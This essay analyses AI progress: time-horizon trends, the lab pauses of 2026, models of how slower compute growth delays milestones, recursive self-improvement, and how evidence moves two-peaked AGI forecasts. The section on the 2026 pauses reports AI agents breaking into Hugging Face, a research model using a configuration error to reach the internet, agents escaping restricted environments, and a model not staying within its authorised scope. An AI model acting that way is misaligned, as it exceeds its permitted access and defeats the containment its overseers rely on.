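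The measurements showed no plateau. OpenAI's figure of 16.4 index points a year, measured from the month GPT-5 came out, is slightly above Epoch AI's average for the longer period. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The reports of late 2024 may well have been right about pre-training, but they were a poor guide to progress as a whole because companies had found another way to improve their models.

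That other way may also have limits. The same analysis projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of companies' computing power. While reinforcement learning uses only a small share, a company can give it ten times as much computing power without spending much more overall. After that, the amount it uses can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power.

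It isn't clear whether this has begun. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data at Anthropic that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Stanford's AI100 study, published five days after METR's review, said that scaling was reaching its limits.

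### How sceptics and believers read the same results

Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, says that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He could be right even if the Epoch index rises by 14 points every year, because he claims that the progress it measures is in the wrong direction. A steady trend is stronger evidence against Marcus, who has repeatedly argued that the technology is reaching diminishing returns. In September 2026, he disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, was AGI.

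Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He had worked on self-driving cars, where going from 90% to 99% reliability took about as much effort as going from 99% to 99.9%. On this view, the 50% horizon measures how impressive a system's demonstrations can be, but a system that fails half the time is still far from replacing anyone.

People who expect fast progress put more weight on what companies have built but not released. Zvi thinks METR's review suggests that AI could take over its own development within about a year. He also cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by year's end.

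Greenblatt best explains why both sides can find support in the data. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he estimates that in March 2026 AI's 50% horizon was already between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, at least 20 times longer than on METR's tasks. On these tasks, the AI can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until it passes them, so a single mistake doesn't make it fail. When it can't check its work, it makes poor choices and often doesn't notice. He thinks its judgement is improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks.

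This would explain how AI could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and still fail at most of the inference coding it gets at OpenAI. (The proof, which Zvi, in *AI #196*, credits to Claude and Levent Alpoge, is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.)

The main disagreement is whether ability on checkable tasks will spread to other tasks. If it won't, results on real company tasks should fall steadily further behind test scores. Greenblatt thought in the spring that the gap between METR's tasks and typical company tasks was only a factor of two or three and wasn't growing quickly. Naam now says it is much larger and widening. Another year of OpenAI's data, with the same mix of tasks throughout, would do much to settle this.

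### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, which is a deliberate slowdown. The table shows where things stood in early December.

| Company | What it held back | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Resumed |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, from 20 September | Resumed on 1 October |
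| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Training of its next generation of models | Postponed by at least six weeks, to January |

The August pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of agents look for other ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because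 the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI stopped because its models could do things that its security couldn't contain. None of this suggests that AI had reached a technical limit. Containment could still limit progress if each new generation takes longer to secure than the last, but an 11-day pause is little evidence of that so far.

Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret. The company gave safety as its reason, but the Hungarian press report *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (Világgazdaság, 2026) points out that shareholders may benefit too. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing, only 27% of it to serve paying customers. A company short of money or ideas could also describe a delay as caution. METR's review makes a shortage of ideas seem unlikely, at least up to October.

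The pauses are too short to show up in the trends. The Epoch index rises 14 points a year, so a six-week delay would lower it by about 1.6 points. But pauses can distort short-term figures. OpenAI reported that the value of the agent time its typical researcher used rose 62% from September to October, from $1,500 to $2,400 a day. Some of that rise may be recovery, because OpenAI had stopped using its best models internally for the last third of September.

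When companies shelve releases, charts of public models can flatten even though unreleased models keep improving. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that perplexity might help companies coordinate a slowdown. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI has published this figure for its own models over time and asked other companies to do the same. If they did, outsiders could see whether pre-training had slowed without waiting for a release, but they would miss gains from reinforcement learning.

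## How much would slower growth in computing power delay AI?

Slower growth in computing power could delay the most demanding AI milestones by many years but hardly affect the easier ones. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that if OpenAI's spending followed the company's own forecast, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. This result assumes that the length of the tasks AI can complete depends closely on compute, the amount of calculation companies use to develop AI. AI that does AI research could weaken that dependence.

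### From compute to time horizons

Companies use research compute to train models and to run experiments that help them find better algorithms. The model has one equation for each use. The equation for training is

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. The product *AC* is effective compute, which Cotra's study also used. *F* is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

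The equation for algorithms is

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) *E*^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much running more experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

The next step is to turn these quantities into growth rates, written *g*. Effective compute is a product, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of *A* and *C*:

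*g*(*Y*) = γ × [*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*)]

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

Dividing the equation for algorithms by *A* shows that *g*(*A*) is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. Extra experiments raise this fraction, and better algorithms lower it because the easy improvements have gone. The fraction stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, which means that

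*g*(*A*) = (λ/β) × *g*(*E*)

Algorithms therefore improve at a steady rate only if companies keep increasing the number of experiments they run. If *E* stopped growing, algorithms would still get better, but more and more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment period, which they estimate lasts months when compute is growing fast.

Now suppose a company always splits its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both then grow at the same rate as total research compute, *R*:

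*g*(*Y*) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*(*R*)

Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so the multiplier in front of *g*(*R*) must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Slower growth in compute delays AI by limiting both the size of training runs and the number of experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and use a λ/β of about 0.95 for OpenAI. With those values, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same. If compute for experiments also grows tenfold, the horizon becomes nearly eight times as long once the resulting improvements in algorithms are complete.

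### Testing the model

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They fitted lines with a shared slope to 30 data points from several benchmarks. The fit had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on its line.

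The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. One reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had less text than it could have used efficiently. Replacing each model's actual compute with the amount an efficiently trained model would have needed raised the R² to 0.949.

Two model families are not much evidence, and some flattening remained. The researchers also had to infer most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and they measured Llama's less carefully than METR usually does. More importantly, the test covers only the link between training and ability, not the assumption that critics dispute, which is that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments.

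Events since 2024 also fit the model poorly. Time horizons used to double about every seven months and now double about every four, so under the model, research compute should have started growing faster too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, but only about half of it went to research and training in 2025. In 2024 the share was closer to 70%, judging by Epoch AI's spending estimates. OpenAI's research compute therefore roughly tripled in 2025, so its growth did not speed up. Reinforcement learning may have made better use of the compute, or AI may have begun to speed up research, but the model includes neither effect.

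### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based their projections on OpenAI's research compute since 2018, which they pieced together partly from its tax filings. For later years, they used the company's spending forecast, reported in the press in September 2025. In that forecast, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue after 2030.

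The delay was about two years for week-long tasks at 50% success. For month-long tasks, it was about four years at 50% success and seven at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because AI reaches that success rate later, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after growth in compute has slowed.

An invented example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months for two years (six doublings), then grows at half or a quarter of that rate.

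| Doublings needed | No slowdown | Growth falls to a half | Growth falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 8 | 2.7 years | 3.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 12 | 4.0 years | 6.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 20 | 6.7 years | 11.3 years | 20.7 years |

In the bottom right corner, the first six doublings take two years and the other 14 take 16 months each, or 18.7 years. If *T* is the wait without a slowdown, *s* the time until the slowdown begins and *f* the fraction of the growth rate that remains, the delay is

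(*T* − *s*) × (1/*f* − 1)

The delay for 20 doublings is therefore 4.7 × 3 = 14 years, but a milestone that AI reaches within two years isn't delayed at all. People who disagree about how far away AGI is will also disagree about how much a slowdown matters, even if they expect the same slowdown.

If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, delays could be much longer. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute grows, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

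### What could limit compute

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of AI chips has grown because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts their combined share at 15 to 20% at the end of 2025. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years.

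After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply. To keep quadrupling its compute, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already greatly speeding up economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop, because companies would keep adding chips even if their budgets stopped growing, and the chips would keep improving.

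The supply of chips is already growing more slowly than the leading companies' budgets. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Memory is taking up more of those budgets, rising from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

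Electricity also limits growth in computing power. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold, which is still very fast. Sites with a large power connection and the right permits are scarce, so Anthropic is having data centres built at five sites at once.

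People disagree about whether money will run short. The Information reported that capital was becoming the main bottleneck, citing an estimate by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found almost $50 billion of debt financing for a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. The lenders included investment funds and banks.

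That is good evidence that finance won't stop growth in the next year or so, but weaker evidence about 2029. Most of the lenders wanted a guarantee from Google or the chipmaker Broadcom, in case Anthropic or the company that rents data centres for it stopped paying. Lenders without Broadcom's guarantee charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt, partly because they would also be repaid later in a default. Guarantors can't take on unlimited risk. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by the five largest cloud and data-centre companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would depend more on borrowing.

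Growth in research compute could slow even if growth in total compute didn't, because paying customers use the same chips. Epoch AI found in May that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A company short of chips has to choose between serving customers now and training its next model.

### Updating the spending plans

OpenAI has raised its spending plans since Whitfill and colleagues made their projections. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, OpenAI planned in early 2026 to spend $32 billion on training that year, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030. Digital Today, a Korean news site, cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $121 billion for research compute in 2028. Both reports put OpenAI's 2028 cash burn at $85 billion, so they probably describe the same forecast.

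Subtracting the first three years' spending from the total leaves about $222 billion for 2029 and 2030, or $111 billion a year. OpenAI's research spending would therefore stop growing after 2028.

The table converts this plan into inputs for the model, on the assumption that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, which is roughly the historical rate. In the model's data, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models both grew about 3.3-fold a year. The last column compares each year's compute growth with that rate on a logarithmic scale.

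| Year | Planned research spending | Growth in research compute | Growth rate compared with the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $65 billion | 2.6-fold | 82% |
| 2028 | $121 billion | 2.4-fold | 74% |
| 2029 and 2030 | about $111 billion a year | about 1.3-fold a year | 22% |

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that a newer plan, presented in July, calls for spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure through 2030, compared with $665 billion for training and running models in the early-2026 forecast. If all the extra money were spent in 2029 and 2030, and two-thirds of it went to research as in the earlier plan, compute would grow at about 42% of its past rate in those years instead of 22%. This is only a rough upper estimate, because the two totals may not cover the same categories of spending. OpenAI may also be unable to pay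 for the plan. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, the company expects total revenue of $840 billion over the period, less than it plans to spend on compute alone.

The starting point has also changed. In May, METR published an 80% time horizon of just over 3 hours, which is fewer than six doublings from a working month of 167 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, apart from the slowdown shown in the table, AI reaches month-long tasks at 80% success in mid-2028, only about three months late. If the doubling time returns to seven months, AI reaches them between 2031 and 2033, about two to four years late. Both delays are shorter than the original seven years because AI is already closer to month-long tasks.

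Spending plans for 2029 are not very reliable. Within about a year, OpenAI raised its forecast of the cash it would burn in 2028 from $11 billion to $47 billion and then to $85 billion. Revenue has been growing quickly enough to support larger plans. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion.

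### Ord's case for slower progress from 2027

Toby Ord expects progress to slow only slightly before 2027 and noticeably from then on. His argument is mainly about how much companies gain from extra compute, so it would apply even if they could afford all the compute they wanted.

Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. Even if compute quadrupled every year, that would take ten years. But a small fall in error can bring a large gain in ability. If γ is 0.45, a million times the compute would make the time horizon about 500 times as long, even without better algorithms. (This extends the trend well beyond the range that Whitfill and colleagues tested.)

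Ord thinks companies could increase the compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and perhaps another tenfold after that. But he considers this inefficient. He compared two charts OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. Giving the model 100 times as much compute while it answered raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the larger gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. The benefits of reinforcement learning also come largely from teaching models to make good use of longer answers, and companies have to pay for the extra length every time someone uses the model.

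Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these costs don't last. The price of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) to score 27% on the FrontierMath test, and by December a newer model needed about 5 million. A job that cost $50,000 when AI could first do it might cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts had few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and because better training methods can more than double the gains from reinforcement learning.

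Redwood Research argues that costs have risen because models are doing longer tasks. It estimates that AI costs about 3% as much as a person for tasks at the AI's 50% time horizon, and that this percentage hasn't risen.

The replies are convincing about whether people will be able to afford AI once it can do a job, but less so about how soon it will be able to do new jobs, because making existing abilities cheaper to use doesn't by itself create new ones. Ord's prediction is mostly about 2027 and later, so the steady growth of 2026 is weak evidence against it. If he is right and compute also slows, the delays would be longer than in the model's standard version.

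### Can AI research make up for missing compute?

The main objection to the model is that algorithms might keep improving without more compute if AI does the research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that they exclude this possibility by assumption. In their equation, only compute for experiments improves algorithms, so adding a million brilliant AI researchers would not speed up progress. The AI Futures Project's model does let AI speed up AI research.

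*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a process could sustain itself. Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. The remaining improvements may be harder to find, which slows research, but the better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which speeds research up. If the two effects together raise the rate of new improvements by more than 1%, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. If they raise it by less, progress gradually slows unless people add researchers or chips.

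They estimate that this acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point, so the process doesn't yet sustain itself. But they think the gain is rising, and they don't rule out an acceleration soon.

AI can partly offset a slowdown even below that threshold. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then lowers the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. In this model, research labour would have to grow more than fivefold a year to cancel the slowdown completely.

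Current gains might provide about that much. If the index rises 14 points a year and each point raises productivity by 9%, productivity grows 3.3-fold a year (1.09^14). With staff growing 1.6-fold, effective labour would grow 5.3-fold a year. But if compute stopped growing, labour would have to grow almost twentyfold a year to compensate.

This calculation probably overstates AI's contribution. The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and people have misjudged this before. The equation also treats extra labour as a substitute for missing experiments, but researchers with many promising ideas may still have to wait for the chips to test them.

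METR's review of Anthropic is the best evidence that AI is already helping to speed up AI progress, because progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. But Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing about fourfold a year. Nobody has seen what AI researchers can do when compute hardly grows, which is the case that matters for a slowdown.

Waiting for progress to speed up visibly may not settle the question in time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a threshold above which each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. AI research could cross this threshold before anyone noticed faster progress, and progress could also be fast while research remained below it.

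Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other work. A milestone such as the automated coder might then arrive on time while the automation of every occupation was delayed by years. Forecasters who are unsure whether AI will take over its own research before growth in compute slows can end up with a distribution with two peaks, one within a few years and the other much later.

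## Why can a little evidence move a forecast by decades?

A little evidence can move a forecaster's median by decades if she thinks AGI will come either within a few years or much later, with little chance in between. Many forecasters think today's growth could either continue long enough to reach AGI around 2030 or run out first, in which case the remaining progress would take decades. If the probability they give the early outcome falls from slightly above 50% to slightly below, their median moves decades later.

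### Why the yearly chance might fall after 2030

The best-known argument for this shape is Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, points out that AI improves because companies keep adding compute and researchers. When he wrote, the total compute available for AI was tripling every year, and OpenAI's staff had grown from about 300 to 3,000 in four years. He expected money, chips, electricity and skilled people to start running short between 2028 and 2032. Progress would then slow unless AI was good enough to take over much of the research.

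Slower growth in compute lowers the chance of AGI in any given year. Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, and when growth is slower, companies try fewer of the possible amounts each year. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* quotes an interview in which Carl Shulman made this point. He thought the chance of AGI per year was unusually high because compute for machine learning had been growing about four times as fast as in most of the field's history.

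Suppose AGI needs somewhere between one and a trillion times today's effective compute. That range spans twelve factors of ten, and we can assume the required amount is equally likely to lie in each. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, each year covers one factor of ten and adds 8.3 percentage points to the chance that AGI has arrived. After six years, that chance is 50%. If growth then slows to 50% a year, each factor of ten takes 5.7 years, so each year adds only about 1.5 points and the remaining six factors take 34 years.

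This calculation gives a high yearly chance at first and then a long, low tail, which is enough to make the median unstable. There would be a second peak only if the yearly chance rose again, for example because a new approach to AI took a generation to develop. Dwarkesh Patel, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), described the outlook as "this decade or bust", then added that "bust" meant a lower chance per year. He thinks the world might still look fairly normal in the 2040s if AGI doesn't come this decade.

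Todd probably overstates how sharp the slowdown would be. He says that if compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of 2.5. But at 50% a year, tripling takes 2.7 years instead of one, so the advance would take just under seven years. (Fourteen is about right if 50% is the growth of the two combined.)

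In 2025, Todd gave the two futures roughly equal chances. By May 2026, he was describing three scenarios to Qureshi (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast. AI companies might automate AI research within a couple of years and reach AGI by about 2030. Bottlenecks might delay that automation until the early 2030s. Or the current approach might stop yielding gains, leading to a plateau of "potentially several decades". The middle scenario fills only the early part of the gap between the two futures.

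### Objections to the argument

*Views on when AGI comes* accepts Shulman's reasoning only if companies are increasing every input that AGI needs. Its author thinks these inputs include fundamental ideas about intelligence. Hiring more researchers produces such ideas only slowly, in the author's view, because many new researchers work on variations of the same ideas and some insights have to come before others. The essay gives AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the first 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 years after that. The yearly chance therefore stays level or rises, from between 0.2% and 1% at first to about 1% later.

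The essay's author admits that these numbers are little more than guesses, but later defended the general view against the much shorter timeline of *AI 2027* in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. Someone who agrees has almost no early peak in probability, so a disappointing year for AI would hardly change their forecast date.

Another objection, which Todd himself made in 2026, is that growth may not slow on schedule because AI is starting to pay for itself. The leading companies' revenue had grown about fivefold, which together with better chips gave them roughly ten times as much compute. Recently, ten times the compute had brought in about ten times the revenue, which could buy the next increase in compute. If this continues, it would mostly delay the fall in the yearly chance rather than prevent it, because revenue can't remove every physical limit.

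It is also unclear why the slow picture should last for decades. If fast growth takes AI most of the way, a few more years at a slower pace might be enough to finish. One online forecaster expected progress to slow after 2029 but thought that about ten more years of better chips and algorithms would probably be enough. This is the most serious objection to a two-peaked timeline, because it puts the peaks closer together, so the median would move less. The calculation with twelve factors of ten assumes we know almost nothing about how far away AGI is, but we have at least some evidence from measurements such as time horizons.

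### A worked example

In this invented example, a forecaster at the start of 2027 gives the fast picture a 60% chance, spread evenly from 2027 through 2032 at 10% a year. She gives the slow picture 40%, spread evenly from the start of 2040 to the start of 2080 at 1% a year. Her running total reaches 50% at the end of 2031, which is her median.

Then an important new model disappoints. She thinks a result this poor had a 30% chance of happening in the fast picture and a 60% chance in the slow one, so the evidence is twice as likely if the slow picture is true. Bayes' rule gives her new probability for the fast picture:

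P(fast | evidence) = P(fast) × P(evidence | fast) / [P(fast) × P(evidence | fast) + P(slow) × P(evidence | slow)]

= (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.42 = 43%

The slow picture now has the other 57%. Her new median is the date when the running total reaches 50%. The fast picture adds 42.9 points by the end of 2032, so the other 7.1 must come from the slow one. That is one-eighth of the slow picture's 57.1 points, and one-eighth of its 40 years is five years. Her median is now the start of 2045.

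| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 | 60% | 43% |
| 25% date | mid-2029 | mid-2030 |
| Median | end of 2031 | start of 2045 |
| 75% date | start of 2055 | mid-2062 |
| Mean | start of 2042 | early 2047 |

The median moves 13 years, much further than anything else in the table, but the probability she gives any particular year hardly changes. It falls from 10% to about 7% for each year from 2027 to 2032, and rises from 1% to 1.4% for each year in the slow picture.

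How far a median moves depends on how much probability lies near it. If each year around the median has probability *d*, shifting an amount Δ of probability from before the median to after it moves the median by about Δ/*d* years. Shifting one percentage point moves the median about five weeks when each year has a 10% probability, and a year when each has 1%. The years in the gap have no probability, so a small shift can move the median across all of them. If the probability of the fast picture falls from 51% to 49%, the median moves from late 2032 to late 2040.

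The median moves much less when the distribution has one peak. Suppose another forecaster also has a median at the end of 2031 and gives AGI a 60% chance by the end of 2032. Her yearly chances rise to a peak of 13% in 2030 and 2031, then decline steadily from 9% in 2033 to 1% in 2040. She sees the same disappointing model and also considers it twice as likely if AGI comes after 2032 as if it comes by then. Her chance of AGI by the end of 2032 falls to 43%, as before. But she now gives 2033 alone a chance of almost 13%, so her median moves only about a year and a half, to the middle of 2033.

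The two forecasters agree on the evidence and on the chance of AGI by the end of 2032. A journalist who compared only their medians would conclude that one of them had greatly overreacted.

Real forecasters rarely assign zero probability to the years between the two pictures. If the first forecaster had spread her 40% evenly starting in 2033 instead of 2040, the same evidence would have moved her median to late 2038. That is still a jump of almost seven years, so a large jump doesn't require a gap with zero probability.

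A forecast can move by decades even without new evidence. Todd wrote that although he thought of his two futures as roughly 50:50, his estimate varied between 30% and 80% "depending on the day". With the dates in this example, putting 80% on the fast picture gives a median of late 2030, and putting 30% on it gives mid-2051. A thoughtful person could give both answers in good faith, a week apart.

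The same thing can happen to a group, even if none of its members has a two-peaked forecast. Suppose 60 of 100 experts are sure of the fast picture and 40 are sure of the slow one. Averaging their forecasts gives the same curve as the first forecaster's. If just 17 of them change sides, the group's date moves by about 13 years.

### When the date passes

A year without AGI is also evidence, and the same rule applies. In the example, the fast picture gives a one-third chance that AGI will still not have arrived by the end of 2030, because two of its six years remain. The slow picture makes this certain. If nothing else has changed, the probability of the fast picture becomes

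(0.6 × 1/3) / (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 33%

and the median moves to the start of 2050. The table shows what happens after each year.

| No AGI by the end of | Chance of the fast picture | Chance of AGI in the next year | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | 10% | end of 2031 |
| 2027 | 56% | 11% | mid-2032 |
| 2028 | 50% | 13% | anywhere from the end of 2032 to the start of 2040 |
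| 2029 | 43% | 14% | start of 2045 |
| 2030 | 33% | 17% | start of 2050 |
| 2031 | 20% | 20% | start of 2055 |
| 2032 | 0% | 0% | start of 2060 |

Reaching the end of 2029 without AGI counts against the fast picture exactly as much as the disappointing model did. Half of the fast picture's six years will have passed by then, so the lack of AGI is twice as likely under the slow picture as under the fast one.

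In the third column, the chance of AGI in the next year rises even though the fast picture becomes less likely. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) analyses the same effect in people looking for lost things. For example, a letter might have a 60% chance of being in a desk with six drawers, each equally likely to hold it. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to a third, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%.

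So at the end of 2030, the forecaster could correctly say both that AGI is probably two decades away and that she has never thought it more likely to arrive in the coming year. An organisation that heard only the new median might relax even though her estimate of the near-term chance had risen.

The chance that AGI arrives in the next year doesn't always rise as time passes. If a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does, her median is always about six and a half years away. Each year that AGI doesn't arrive, her median date moves a year later, which looks like the habit that sceptics accuse AI forecasters of. The moving date alone can't show whether she has reasoned badly.

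### What to report besides the median

The most useful thing a forecaster can publish is the chance for each year, or for a few fixed periods. In the example, these figures show that the evidence lowered the total chance for the years up to 2032 by 17 percentage points. Readers can judge that change by asking whether the new model was really twice as likely to disappoint in the slow picture. If they see only that the forecast date moved from 2031 to 2045, they can't make that judgment unless they know the shape of the whole forecast.

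As a shorter alternative, a forecaster can give quartiles, the dates by which they think AGI has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* does this for a related question, the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. It gives a 25% chance that this takes less than one year, 50% that it takes less than four and 75% that it takes less than ten.

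In the worked example, the 25% date moves by one year and the 75% date by seven and a half. In another forecast, either date could jump because it lies next to a gap. But all three quartiles are unlikely to lie next to gaps at once, so a reader who sees one jump while the others barely move can guess that it crossed a gap.

Quartiles also show when a forecaster has become less certain. In the example, the gap between the 25% and 75% dates grows from 25.5 to 32 years, even though she has more evidence. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its forecast for the automated coder. The project replied that it should on average, but that evidence for a later date might widen the forecast, because the forecast spreads late arrivals over more years.

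### Should forecasters be able to predict their own revisions?

People who keep moving their dates in the same direction attract suspicion, because if a forecaster knows that next year's news will make her push her date back, she should push it back now.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, explains that a forecaster who reasons well may know which way her probability will probably move, but she shouldn't expect it to move on average. In his example, someone is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. There is a 99% chance that her confidence will rise by one point and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out, so she has no reason to change her mind before opening the newspaper.

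The forecaster in the worked example is in a similar position at the start of 2027. There is a 90% chance that AGI doesn't arrive that year, which would lower her probability for the fast picture from 60% to 55.6%, and a 10% chance that it does, which would raise that probability to 100%. Her expected probability at the end of the year is therefore still 0.9 × 55.6% + 0.1 × 100% = 60%. She should expect many small moves towards the slow picture and allow for one large move towards the fast one.

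Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already think is probably true, but he describes exceptions. Suppose you are on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign halfway there will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You will probably reach the halfway point and see no sign, and your chance of dying will then rise to 10%. You can predict this rise even though you expect to survive.

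The rule also limits how far a probability is likely to move. A forecaster should never give more than a 1/*x* chance that her probability for something will later be *x* times as high. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2035 should think it at most 20% likely that she will ever give it 50%. If she thought this was more than 20% likely, her average future probability would be above 10%, so she should raise her estimate today.

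The revisions in the table stay within this limit. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, her probability for the slow picture will have risen every year, from 40% to 100%. She should have given that 2.5-fold rise at most a 40% chance at the start, and she gave it exactly 40%.

Carlsmith suspects that he has broken this rule himself. He expected language models to improve quickly, yet he felt alarmed when he tried the new ones, as if he had learned something unexpected. He thinks people often agree with a prediction in the abstract but don't take it seriously until they see it happen. A forecaster who is confident that next year's models will impress her into shortening her timeline should make most of that change now. The same applies if she can already tell that the next delayed release will make her lengthen it.

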